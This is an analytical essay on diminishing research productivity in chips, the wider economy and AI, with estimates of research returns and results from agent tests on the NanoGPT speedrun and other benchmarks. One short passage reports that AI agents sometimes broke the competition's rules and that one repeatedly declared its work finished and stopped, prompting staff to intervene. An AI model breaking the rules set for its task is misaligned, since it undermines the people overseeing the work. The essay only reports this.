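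Guzey and his co-authors also try to reverse the result for chips. They start from the estimate of an 8-fold rise in research, which counts only work related to semiconductors. They then suppose that half of this work was for other uses, such as solar cells, which leaves a 4-fold rise. If the typical chip researcher fell from the top 0.25% of ability to the top 0.75%, they reason, each would have a quarter as many ideas, and the rise would disappear. Finally, if ageing companies also made research twice as difficult, chip ideas would have become twice as easy to find.

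However, only the first of these adjustments comes from measurements of the chip industry. The adjustment for ability uses studies of mathematically gifted young people, and those for other uses and for ageing companies are guesses. Guzey and his co-authors call the exercise hypothetical and think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed to double chip density really stayed constant. Bloom and his co-authors reply by asking whether anyone believes that the industry had no more researchers of a given quality in 2005 than in 1975. The exercise is still useful because it shows how much of an 18-fold rise might reflect changes in people and companies, and how little we can learn about this from the data.

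### Patents and growth

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the usual conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find, using data on patents from all US firms over 45 years. It treats a patent as an idea and finds that, on average, patents per unit of R&D have increased. The link between growth in a firm's patenting and growth in its labour productivity has stayed fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patenting doesn't account for has declined.

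On this evidence, the slowdown originates outside the laboratory. An essay in the magazine Asterisk suggests that it may have happened because ideas have become harder to sell rather than harder to find. If so, the economy-wide figures give less support to the effort claim, because a good idea that nobody buys adds nothing to measured productivity.

Patents are an uncertain measure, though, because firms can patent smaller advances than they used to, or file patents mainly to block competitors. The steady link with labour productivity is some evidence that patents haven't become worthless, but that link is with growth in patenting, not the number of patents. To keep its patenting growing by 5% a year, a firm needs seven times as many patents a year after four decades. Unless patents per unit of R&D rise just as fast, it needs more R&D too. Fort and her co-authors could therefore be right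 that researchers find patentable ideas as easily as ever, even if Bloom and his co-authors are also right that steady growth takes more and more research.

The finding on chips is more relevant to AI than the one on the whole economy. Transistor counts directly measure what the engineers were trying to improve, so they don't depend on whether customers bought the chips or how statisticians valued them.

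### The burden of knowledge

If each researcher achieves less than before, new ideas may have become harder to find, or something about the researchers may have changed. According to Bloom and colleagues' summary of a 2009 paper by Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones), inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and research teams were growing. Benjamin Jones attributed both trends to the burden of knowledge, the growing amount that newcomers to a field have to learn.

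He also found that inventors were becoming more specialised, as his explanation predicts. Narrow specialists need colleagues who know the rest of the field, which would explain the larger teams. Inventors in fields with more accumulated knowledge were more specialised and worked in larger teams, but surprisingly, they were about the same age at first invention as inventors in other fields. They seem to have handled the heavier burden mostly by narrowing their expertise, not by studying longer than inventors in other fields.

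The burden of knowledge explains all these trends and most of the differences between fields, which makes it more convincing than any one of the alternatives. Other changes could still produce some of the trends. Universities might lengthen training because there are too few jobs, and teams might grow because equipment has become expensive or communication easier.

The burden slows research even if researchers are as talented as before. A chemist who starts work at 30 instead of 27 loses three years of research, and a team of five specialists spends time explaining things to one another. This slowdown supports the effort claim. It would support the ability claim only if some idea required one person to hold all the relevant knowledge, because a larger team might then never find it.

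The burden of knowledge would be much lighter for AI than for human researchers, who each have to learn the field from the beginning. A developer can train a model once and copy it with all its knowledge, which can cover several specialities. However, the burden also includes skills that people pick up from colleagues or at the laboratory bench, and a model can't learn those from published papers.

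### Whether researchers have become less able

A growing profession may also recruit less able people. If the best candidates become researchers first, each expansion brings in people somewhat less suited to the work, and average productivity falls even if ideas are no harder to find.

Suppose a field doubles from 100 researchers to 200, and the newcomers are half as productive as the original 100. Output rises by 50%, so productivity per person falls by 25%. Bloom and his co-authors say their method allows for this because it measures spending, and less able researchers earn less. If the newcomers earn half as much, spending also rises by only 50% and the apparent fall disappears. But if they earn 90% as much, spending rises by 90%, and measured productivity falls by about 21% even though the problems are as hard as before.

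The adjustment therefore works only if pay reflects ability. Guzey and colleagues argue that it doesn't, because researchers' output varies far more than their pay. In 1976, Steve Wozniak, who went on to design Apple's first computers, earned about $25,000 as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard, only 1.22 times the average for men with a degree. The objection is reasonable because pay scales in research are narrow, though one engineer's salary is weak evidence about the whole profession.

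In *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu (2024) build a growth model in which workers choose whether to go into research. They fit it to data on earnings in different sectors, which help to show how well suited the people who chose research were to it. They conclude that researchers' average ability has fallen substantially, and that this explains a substantial part of the decline in research productivity.

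Ekerdt and Wu describe this part of the decline as transitional. Research can't take a growing share of the workforce forever, and once the share stops growing, average ability stops falling. The decline caused by ideas getting harder to find has no such limit. So if they are right, past figures overstate how fast research will keep getting harder. But their estimate infers ability from earnings, which is a weakness if pay in research is as compressed as Guzey and his co-authors believe.

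Lower average ability doesn't mean that a field's best researchers have become less able. When a profession doubles in size, the people who would have joined anyway are still there, so the field can still find ideas as difficult as those it could find before. Ekerdt and Wu's explanation therefore doesn't support the claim that researchers are running out of ideas they can reach.

Guzey and his co-authors suggest that many of the most talented engineers moved from chips to software, and note that Google employs more graduates of Harvard and MIT than any other company. A field that loses its best people could become unable to solve its hardest problems, no matter how much it spends on replacing them. Nobody has shown that this happened in chips, and the industry kept up its rate of improvement throughout the period Bloom and his co-authors studied.

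### Whether discoveries have become less disruptive

The figures so far measure how much progress researchers make, but not whether it comes from fundamental discoveries or small refinements. In a 2023 *Nature* study of 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk concluded that both had become less disruptive.

Their measure depends on what later authors cite. When a discovery replaces older work, later authors cite the discovery and stop citing the work it was based on. When it only adds to the older work, they cite both. The score is

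disruptiveness = (papers citing only the discovery − papers citing both) / all papers citing the discovery or the work it was based on

Suppose ten later papers cite a discovery or its sources. If six cite only the discovery, two cite both and two cite only the sources, the discovery scores (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. Scores range from −1 to 1. Park, Leahey and Funk found that the average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field of science they examined. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly the same while the total number of works grew enormously.

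Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that faulty data caused most of this decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, later papers can't appear to cite those references, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Older records are more often incomplete, so as record-keeping improved, these false maximum scores became rarer and the average fell. When they removed papers with no recorded references, most of the decline disappeared.

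Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a significant decline remains even under their critics' own method, and that the critics used a dataset with far more missing references than the original. Both sides could be partly right, since the decline could be real but much smaller than first reported. Another difficulty is that authors now cite more papers, which makes a later paper more likely to cite both a discovery and its sources. That lowers the discovery's score even if discoveries are as important as ever.

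The 90% fall isn't a reliable measure of how much science has changed. The steady number of highly disruptive works may be more informative, although it depends on the same data. If that number is right, scientists are producing many more papers for each breakthrough, which fits the claim that breakthroughs now take more effort. But it would also mean that the number of breakthroughs hasn't fallen, and one would expect it to fall if scientists were reaching the limit of what people can discover.

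### What carries over to AI

These fields kept advancing for decades because research effort grew. The same could be true of AI, but we can't infer from other industries how steeply its difficulty will rise, since an r of 5 in chips and one of 0.3 for the whole economy imply very different futures. Other industries show that research productivity falls faster when effort grows faster. Effort in chips took 43 years to rise 18-fold. Staff numbers at AI laboratories would rise that much in less than three and a half years at the rate Tadepalli estimates for the period since late 2022. Research productivity in AI could therefore fall as much in a few years as it did in chips over several decades, even if ideas get harder to find no more steeply in AI than in chips.

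None of these industries had a tool that could do the research itself. Better chips helped engineers design the next ones, but people still had to supply most of the ideas. Better corn did none of the research needed to breed the next variety. The measurements therefore come from periods when research effort could grow only as fast as companies and governments hired people and bought equipment. If AI can do the research, effort could grow much faster, but the historical figures can't show by how much.

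The longer historical record is more encouraging. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, another post on the Progress Forum, accepts that ideas get harder to find but points out that growth has generally accelerated. It explains that people's ability to find ideas has usually improved faster than ideas have become harder to find. However, much of that improvement came from having more people.

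The record also offers some evidence against the claim that progress needs ever more capable researchers. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry relied on people of ordinary human talent with better tools, longer training and larger teams, and it kept finding ideas that would have been far beyond anyone in 1971. But Bloom and his co-authors could measure productivity only in fields with good records and decades of investment. A field in which nobody could find the next idea would probably have lost its funding long before it produced enough data to study.

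## Research productivity in AI

AI laboratories, like chip makers before them, have sustained progress while greatly increasing their research effort. Economists have asked whether ideas are getting harder to find, and Tamay Besiroglu asked the same about machine learning in *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* He and others have since estimated the returns to research effort, r, for AI and other software. Their central estimates run from about 0.8 to 4, mostly because they measure efficiency and effort in different ways. These estimates imply different answers to whether AI could sustain its own acceleration once it did all the research.

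### Estimating r from growth rates

The simplest method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli's 1.07, for instance, is 0.92 log points a year for efficiency divided by 0.86 for staff. At those rates, efficiency doubles about every nine months, and staff numbers take slightly longer.

Dividing the rate of improvement by the growth rate of research effort gives a reliable r only if both rates have been steady for some time. If a team of fixed size keeps improving a program, its effort isn't growing, so the division gives an infinite r, however slowly the program improves. Similarly, the estimate is too high if growth in effort has slowed, and too low if it has recently sped up.

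Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use Stockfish, an open-source chess program, to show how large the error can be. They measured progress by how much faster a computer would have to be for an old version to play as well as a new one, and effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. When they fitted Jones's equation to about 255 measurements of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024, they got 0.83, which means the simple method had wrongly put r above one.

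Even the better estimate has a weakness, because developers may run more tests when progress looks promising. But Stockfish's records are unusually good. Erdil and colleagues also tried their method on the US economic data that Bloom and his co-authors had used. Research effort and productivity had risen together so smoothly that 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations, and Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out that research effort had no effect on productivity. The data on AI have a similar problem and cover fewer years.

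For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of improvement for each field, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers in that field. They estimated an r of about 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation. With so little data, the results depend partly on the values they considered plausible beforehand.

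Ho and Whitfill (2025) used a similar method for AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The table compares their results with others.

| Field | Source | r | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Jones's equation fitted to Stockfish's records |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Efficiency against number of authors |
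| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Efficiency against number of papers |
| Computer vision | *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Value for a simulation of AI progress |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Efficiency against number of papers |
| Leading AI laboratories | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Efficiency against number of staff |

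Only one range lies entirely above 1, though the sources don't all define their ranges the same way. Eth and Davidson's estimate, which isn't in the table, ranges from 1 to 4.

### Papers, staff and compute

Ho and Whitfill got their figure of 1.89 for language models by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the network design behind most modern language models, uses residual connections, a technique that drew heavily on work in computer vision.

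They also measured the inputs at a single laboratory, OpenAI, since late 2022. Its staff grew by about 0.85 log points a year and its spending on compute by about 1.3. They give compute two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and staff one third, so research effort grew by about 1.15 log points a year. They put efficiency growth at 1.1, which makes r about 0.96, half of what they get from counting papers.

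Compute affects other estimates too. Tadepalli divides by growth in staff alone, because he is modelling AI replacing human labour. If he had divided by 1.15 instead of 0.86, his r would have been 0.80. Leaving out compute credits researchers with discoveries they could make only because they had more chips for experiments.

Counting all staff as researchers can also make r look too low. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading laboratories has grown two- to threefold a year, but they point out that this includes people who aren't researchers. A laboratory with a popular product also hires salespeople, lawyers and support staff. If the number of researchers grew 1.8-fold a year while total staff grew 2.4-fold, Tadepalli's r would rise from 1.07 to about 1.6. Laboratories also use ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly.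 Ho and Whitfill note that including universities would also raise r.

An r above one may not be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration if experiments need compute. With a fixed number of chips, AI can supply more research labour but not more experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour has a third of the weight in research, their estimates of r fall by about two thirds. The estimate of 1.89 becomes about 0.6, and none stays above one.

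This assumes that a 1% rise in research labour always raises total effort by about a third of a percent, however scarce compute becomes. The penalty would be larger if thinking can't replace experiments, and smaller if AI can learn much more from each experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to measure how well labour and experimental compute can replace each other in AI research, and they describe it as inconclusive.

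### How fast efficiency has improved

People disagree even more about efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold a year. The plausible range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. Growth in compute still improved performance more than better algorithms did.

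It is hard to extend such measurements over many years, because each benchmark, or standard test, is useful only for a while. Early models all score close to zero on a hard test, and later models all score close to 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single scale by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

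C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Some models have been tested on several benchmarks, and their scores help place easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. Researchers can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

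One estimate of software efficiency gains starts with families of Llama models that Meta trained in the same way but with different amounts of compute. On average, six times as much compute raised capability by about 0.3 units. Leading models in general gained about 0.3 units a year beyond what their extra compute explained. A year of software improvements therefore raised capability about as much as a sixfold increase in compute.

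However, this depends on how much additional compute raises capability. It raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the same 0.3 units would have taken far more compute. Estimates based on that family alone imply that efficiency grows 20-fold each year, while those based on Llama 2 imply fourfold growth. The full range of estimates for the yearly growth factor is 1 to 50.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho reviews the published estimates, whose error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That guess includes post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to reason or follow instructions, for which developers have published little data. Ho admits that his 2024 study wrongly assumed that all laboratories had equally good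 software at any time. He also notes that one critic thinks the true rate of growth could be as much as nine times slower. Ho co-wrote the chess study, the count of papers and the Llama comparison, so the estimates are less independent than they look.

A simpler comparison implies a lower figure, a gain of two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Like most such comparisons, this one would overstate progress if developers had improved their models more on the tests than on real work.

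To show how much these differences matter, the next table divides various rates of efficiency growth by growth in staff alone (0.86 log points a year) and by growth in staff and compute together (1.15).

| Yearly gain in efficiency | r, counting staff | r, counting staff and compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 3-fold | 1.28 | 0.96 |
| 6-fold | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| 10-fold | 2.68 | 2.00 |

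With a tenfold gain, r is well above one whichever way we count effort. With a threefold gain, whether r exceeds one depends on whether we include compute in effort. At the lowest rate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite for small training runs, r is well below one. The estimates may differ partly because efficiency really has improved at different rates in small and large runs.

### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

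Most estimates assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by removing well-known improvements from a small language model, one at a time, and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. Their effects also overlapped, so together they reduced compute 7.9-fold compared with an older design, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Both figures are far below the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

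Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing progress by training Transformers and LSTMs, a network design that Transformers replaced, with different amounts of compute. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 6.3-fold in runs of 10^15 calculations to 26-fold in runs of 3 × 10^16, according to Epoch AI. They extended the trend to the training runs of 2023, which used about 10^22 calculations, and estimated that early Transformers had a 352-fold advantage over LSTMs at that scale.

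A better balance between model size and the amount of training data gave another 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and all the other improvements included gave only 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, all these gains come to about 3,360-fold. The two improvements that depend on scale account for 88% of the total, measured in doublings.

A laboratory that trains a larger Transformer every year will appear to grow more efficient even if it discovers nothing, because an LSTM would need an ever larger multiple of the compute to match each new model. In one such case, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

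If compute stopped growing, this kind of progress would stop at once. Laboratories would keep the gains they already had, but any further gain would need a new discovery. New discoveries might also become harder, because an idea that looks useless in a small experiment may turn out to work only in a run too large for the available compute. Researchers would also lose the new and fairly easy things to try that come with each increase in scale. An r measured while compute was growing fast is therefore probably too high for a period when it isn't.

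The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards, and the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 calculations. The 352-fold figure therefore comes from extending the trend by at least five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also published little on how best to scale up LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Epoch AI's essay also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Improvements that depend on scale don't explain this well.

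The switch to Transformers alone accounts for 72% of the total gain at 2023 scale, again measured in doublings. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may similarly depend on fundamentally new designs rather than refinements. If so, laboratories could have thousands of people working on refinements and still lack the most important idea. But the value of an idea doesn't show that only exceptional researchers could have found it, since many ordinary attempts might have been enough.

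### Better data

Another possibility is that much of the progress came from better training data rather than better algorithms. According to Epoch AI's essay, the researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of it did. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered text from the internet. They now process that text heavily and add text that other models have written, aimed at the tasks they want the new model to do well.

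Ho finds this plausible because the algorithms don't seem to have changed enough to explain the gains. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their designs differ, but not obviously by that much. Data can make a large difference. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger model, BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and took only 3% as much compute to train.

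Ho isn't fully persuaded, because some studies tried to exclude models trained on other models' output and still found very fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most collections of web text differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three, although the creators of the best one claimed a tenfold gain. The comparison doesn't settle the matter, because text written for particular tasks could help much more than a better selection of web pages.

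If Millidge is right, progress would slow less when compute stopped growing, because developers could keep filtering text and paying experts to write examples without training larger models. But training a model to imitate another works only when the other model is better, so on its own it helps weaker models catch up but doesn't improve the best one. Generating large amounts of text with a model also takes compute, which laboratories would then have to divert from other uses.

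Estimates of r that measure research effort by counting laboratory staff leave out the people who produce training data, although one supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of more than $1 billion. If this effort has grown faster than the number of laboratory staff, the true r is lower than the estimates. Ho and Whitfill add that a self-sustaining acceleration would look less likely if most software progress came from better data.

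### Whether progress has slowed

Capability measures show no slowdown through most of 2026. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that leading models gained 0.35 units a year on their scale before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. This is weak evidence of an acceleration, because their method also detected one in an average of 38% of simulated histories that had none, but it is better evidence that progress hadn't slowed. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, the best score on its index, which uses different units, had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. It rose slightly faster than that between August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150, and September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

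METR's time horizons also grew quickly, from 214 minutes for GPT-5 to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so time horizons might not show a slowdown since then.

Research inputs grew much faster than the pace of progress did. Besides the growth in staff, the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In Jones's equation, if ideas weren't getting harder to find and researchers never duplicated each other's work, progress would speed up in proportion to effort. Staff growing 2.4-fold a year would then make progress nearly six times as fast after two years, but the actual speedup has been far smaller.

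If efficiency has grown at a steady rate since 2022, AI research productivity has halved each time research effort doubled, which is about every ten months counting staff alone and about every seven months counting staff and compute. Research productivity in chips took ten years to halve because effort grew more slowly. An r of around one puts AI between chips and the whole US economy. Some of the fall in AI research productivity may also come from duplicated work, but the available data can't separate this from ideas getting harder to find.

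The shape of a capability curve depends on the measure used, so it can't show whether returns to research are diminishing. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that an increase of 0.55 units on their capability scale, about a year's progress, corresponds to a time horizon about 7.6 times as long. Steady progress on their scale is therefore an accelerating curve when measured by time horizon. Only a comparison of progress with research effort can show whether each gain requires more effort than the last.

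Progress isn't necessarily about to stall just because it takes more and more research effort. Suppose effort had been growing by 1.15 log points a year and its growth rate halved. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of efficiency would eventually halve too, so efficiency would double about every 18 months instead of every nine. At that slower rate, AI would still become about a hundred times as efficient in ten years. A stall would be harder to predict if it happened because the remaining ideas were beyond researchers' reach, since rapidly growing effort could keep progress steady while they used up the ideas they were able to find.

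## Tests of AI agents on research problems

Tests can show fairly directly whether more effort can make up for less ability. Testers can give a weak AI agent more time or money and see whether it catches up with a stronger agent or a person. If it does, the problem needs only more work, but if it stops improving first, the problem probably needs a more capable researcher.

### Early leads that people overtake

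In RE-Bench (2024), METR gave AI agents and human experts the same seven problems in AI research engineering. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. Cunningham and Shetty see roughly this pattern in their apple-picking model, where agents search quickly but can't find the harder improvements.

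In July 2026, METR estimated the "expenditure horizon" of AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight chips. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget, in dollars, at which it makes as much progress on a problem as people would for the same money. The agent does better than people below that budget and worse above it.

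METR estimated the cost of human progress by asking two leading contributors about six of their improvements. The contributors had spent about 140 hours on the six, which together improved training speed by 9.8%. That is about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, and corrected for the model's tendency to underestimate. METR's final estimate was about 16 hours for each 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

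METR then had six AI models try to improve on the March 2026 record, when training took about 86 seconds. Each model had five days and up to $10,000 to cover its own running costs and the chips for its experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, the oldest models, found no speedup that held up when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 managed about 1%. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 would have bought a speedup of about 4%.

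The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. He described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that loads the training data. Some of the rejected changes were too specific to the competition's exact target to be useful elsewhere.

The older models found few improvements and then levelled off, while the newer ones kept finding them after thousands of dollars of spending. But each doubling of spending brought only about the same gain as the one before, so ten more gains of that size would take about a thousand times as much money. More effort can still make up for less ability in principle, but it soon becomes cheaper to pay a person.

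The crossover is uncertain because it depends on the price of human work. If people need only $1,000 for a 1% improvement, both of the best agents fall behind before they have spent $200. If people need $10,000, the agents stay ahead until they have spent about $9,400 and $14,400. METR thinks it probably underestimated human effort, since it left out much of the reading and discussion behind the ideas. The agents also wasted money on experiments, though METR doubts that a cheaper set-up would have raised the horizon or the final speedup much.

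In METR's data on human contributors, a 1% improvement seems to have taken about the same effort throughout the period in which they cut training from three minutes to a minute and a half. The contributors told METR that fewer ideas were left but their own tools and intuition had improved, and that the two effects roughly cancelled. If that's right, steady progress depended on better researchers. The evidence is two people's recollections and an AI model's guesses, and METR doubts that the effort required would stay flat for long.

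### Deep and shallow improvements

Contributors to the speedrun cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes in 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026. The best-known idea, described by Cunningham and Shetty, is Muon, a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training). It cut training time by 21%, and developers have since used it to train models thousands of times larger. AI systems helped with four records. In one, replacing slow loops with faster library functions saved about 1.2%, and in another, combining two operations on the chip saved about 0.9%.

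This comparison is unfair to the AI systems. Muon arrived in October 2024, when training still took half an hour. By the time AI systems contributed, people's improvements were small too, and the six that METR asked about ranged from 0.3% to 3.1%. When a METR researcher classified all 77 records with an AI model's help, the four AI contributions looked much like recent human ones picked at random.

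An idea also doesn't have to be deep to be valuable. Adding two well-known techniques saved 32%, more than Muon did. By the METR researcher's count, ideas that contributors imported from elsewhere made training 6.7 times as fast in total, compared with 3.0 times for ideas they adapted and 1.6 times for ideas they invented. But only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Contributors seem to have used up much of what they could borrow and then had to invent more themselves. METR estimates that each 1% improvement took about eight times as many hours when the idea was original as when it was borrowed.

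Agents can find many shallow improvements if testing each idea takes few resources. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve the training of a similar small model. According to Cunningham and Shetty, it tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20, which together reduced the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Most of them adjusted existing settings. Karpathy said the improvements were real and that he had missed them himself, but that they weren't ground-breaking research.

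The agent could succeed despite being wrong 97% of the time because each test took about five minutes on one chip. If each test had taken a day, running 700 in a row would have taken nearly two years. Developers are closer to the second situation when they have to test an idea in a large training run, which makes a researcher who guesses right more often far more valuable.

Anthropic's results on its own training-code task look much more dramatic. Its models made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast in April 2026. That is a large gain in ability, but the starting code must have left room for a 52-fold speedup. People had already made NanoGPT training about 31 times as fast before METR gave it to Opus 4.8, which found another 1.5% improvement. An agent's score on this kind of test depends heavily on how much work people have already done.

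### Whether stronger models get further

Prime Intellect, a company that develops AI models and tools, reports in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) that agents beat the human record on one version of the speedrun. In this version, contributors may change only the optimiser and related settings, and they try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 carried out about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. Opus reached the target in 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 in 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

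The agents relied heavily on other people's ideas, though. They could read the methods that human contributors were publishing at the time, and Prime Intellect found that the agents needed these methods to keep improving. Its staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or become fixated on one method. Opus repeatedly declared its work finished and stopped, and in its first run it sat idle for about 22 hours.

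Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models in 153 runs without internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The best result humans had claimed by then was 2,600 steps. The table shows some of the agents' results, where fewer steps are better.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
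| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 |

After six days, GPT-5.6 Sol was still behind where Fable 5 had been after one, so on this problem, extra time didn't make up for using a less capable model. Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect gave every model the same number of experiments or the same amount of written output. Fable 5 kept improving for more than a week, which suggests that newer models not only improve faster at first but also level off later.

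The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. Results varied a lot between attempts by the same model, and Prime Intellect usually ran at least three attempts, then continued the best one if it looked promising. The models also ran in different software. But the gap between Fable 5 and most of the other models is large.

GPT-5.5 did far worse here than in the earlier experiment, where it reached 2,950 steps. It also had much less time and no help from staff, so the lack of internet access isn't the only possible reason. Still, the difference is a reason not to credit an agent with everything it achieves while it can read other people's work.

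The weaker models mostly thought of the same ideas as the stronger ones, but did worse because they tested those ideas badly. They gave up on a whole family of methods after one disappointing run, or blamed an idea for a crash that their own code had caused. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and went back to rejected ideas after the rest of the method had changed. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. A researcher's discoveries therefore depend partly on how well it interprets evidence, since a weak one can fail to recognize the value of an idea it has already had.

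On some problems, running more copies of an agent also works less well than letting one agent work for longer. *Infrathon* (2026) tests how well agents can speed up the software that trains and runs AI. It compares one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that use the same total chip time. Across six tasks with GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, the long run did better in nine of twelve comparisons, including all four on whole systems. On small, self-contained calculations, the best of four short runs did about as well as the long one. The difference may arise because larger problems require an agent to learn from its earlier results, and separate copies can't learn from each other's results unless they share them.

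The number of actions an agent takes isn't a good measure of its progress. On one *Infrathon* task, the model GLM took 1,715 actions and the model Qwen took 884, but GLM's code ran at less than half the speed of Qwen's.

### Choosing which experiments to run

Most of these tests combine two skills, writing working code and deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the second skill separately. A person or AI model described experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did the programming for everyone. The test had eight problems from AI development, such as choosing training data, and allowed each attempt up to 40 hours on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

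The test compares researchers by how much chip time they need to get the same result. If the expert needs 20 hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has a multiplier of 2. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% range from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. GPT-4's multiplier was only 0.03. On well-defined problems with quick scoring, the best AI model therefore seems to choose experiments better than good human researchers do.

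This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. It measures how fast a model makes progress, so it gives little evidence about which results the model can't achieve. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared the final results after 40 hours. By that measure, models' performance has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of recent acceleration.

That difference fits the idea that AI research labour is becoming cheaper faster than it is becoming more capable. The evidence is weak, because a slightly better final score may take many times as much computation, and a model that fails to reach a result in 40 hours might reach it in 400.

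Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking could make up for a weaker model. They forced Opus 5.0 to think for longer between experiments, which raised its multiplier by an estimated factor of 1.38 (about six weeks of progress at the recent rate) and the cost of an attempt by 53%. Its results were then statistically indistinguishable from those of the stronger Opus 5.5, so the extra thinking may have covered the gap between these two closely related models. But the 95% range for the gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no benefit.

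The experts still handled chance better. The strongest of them first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Models also did worse when they couldn't see how their work would be scored. Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring on four problems, and the multipliers of both models they tested fell by roughly half, although that is too few problems to be sure of the effect.

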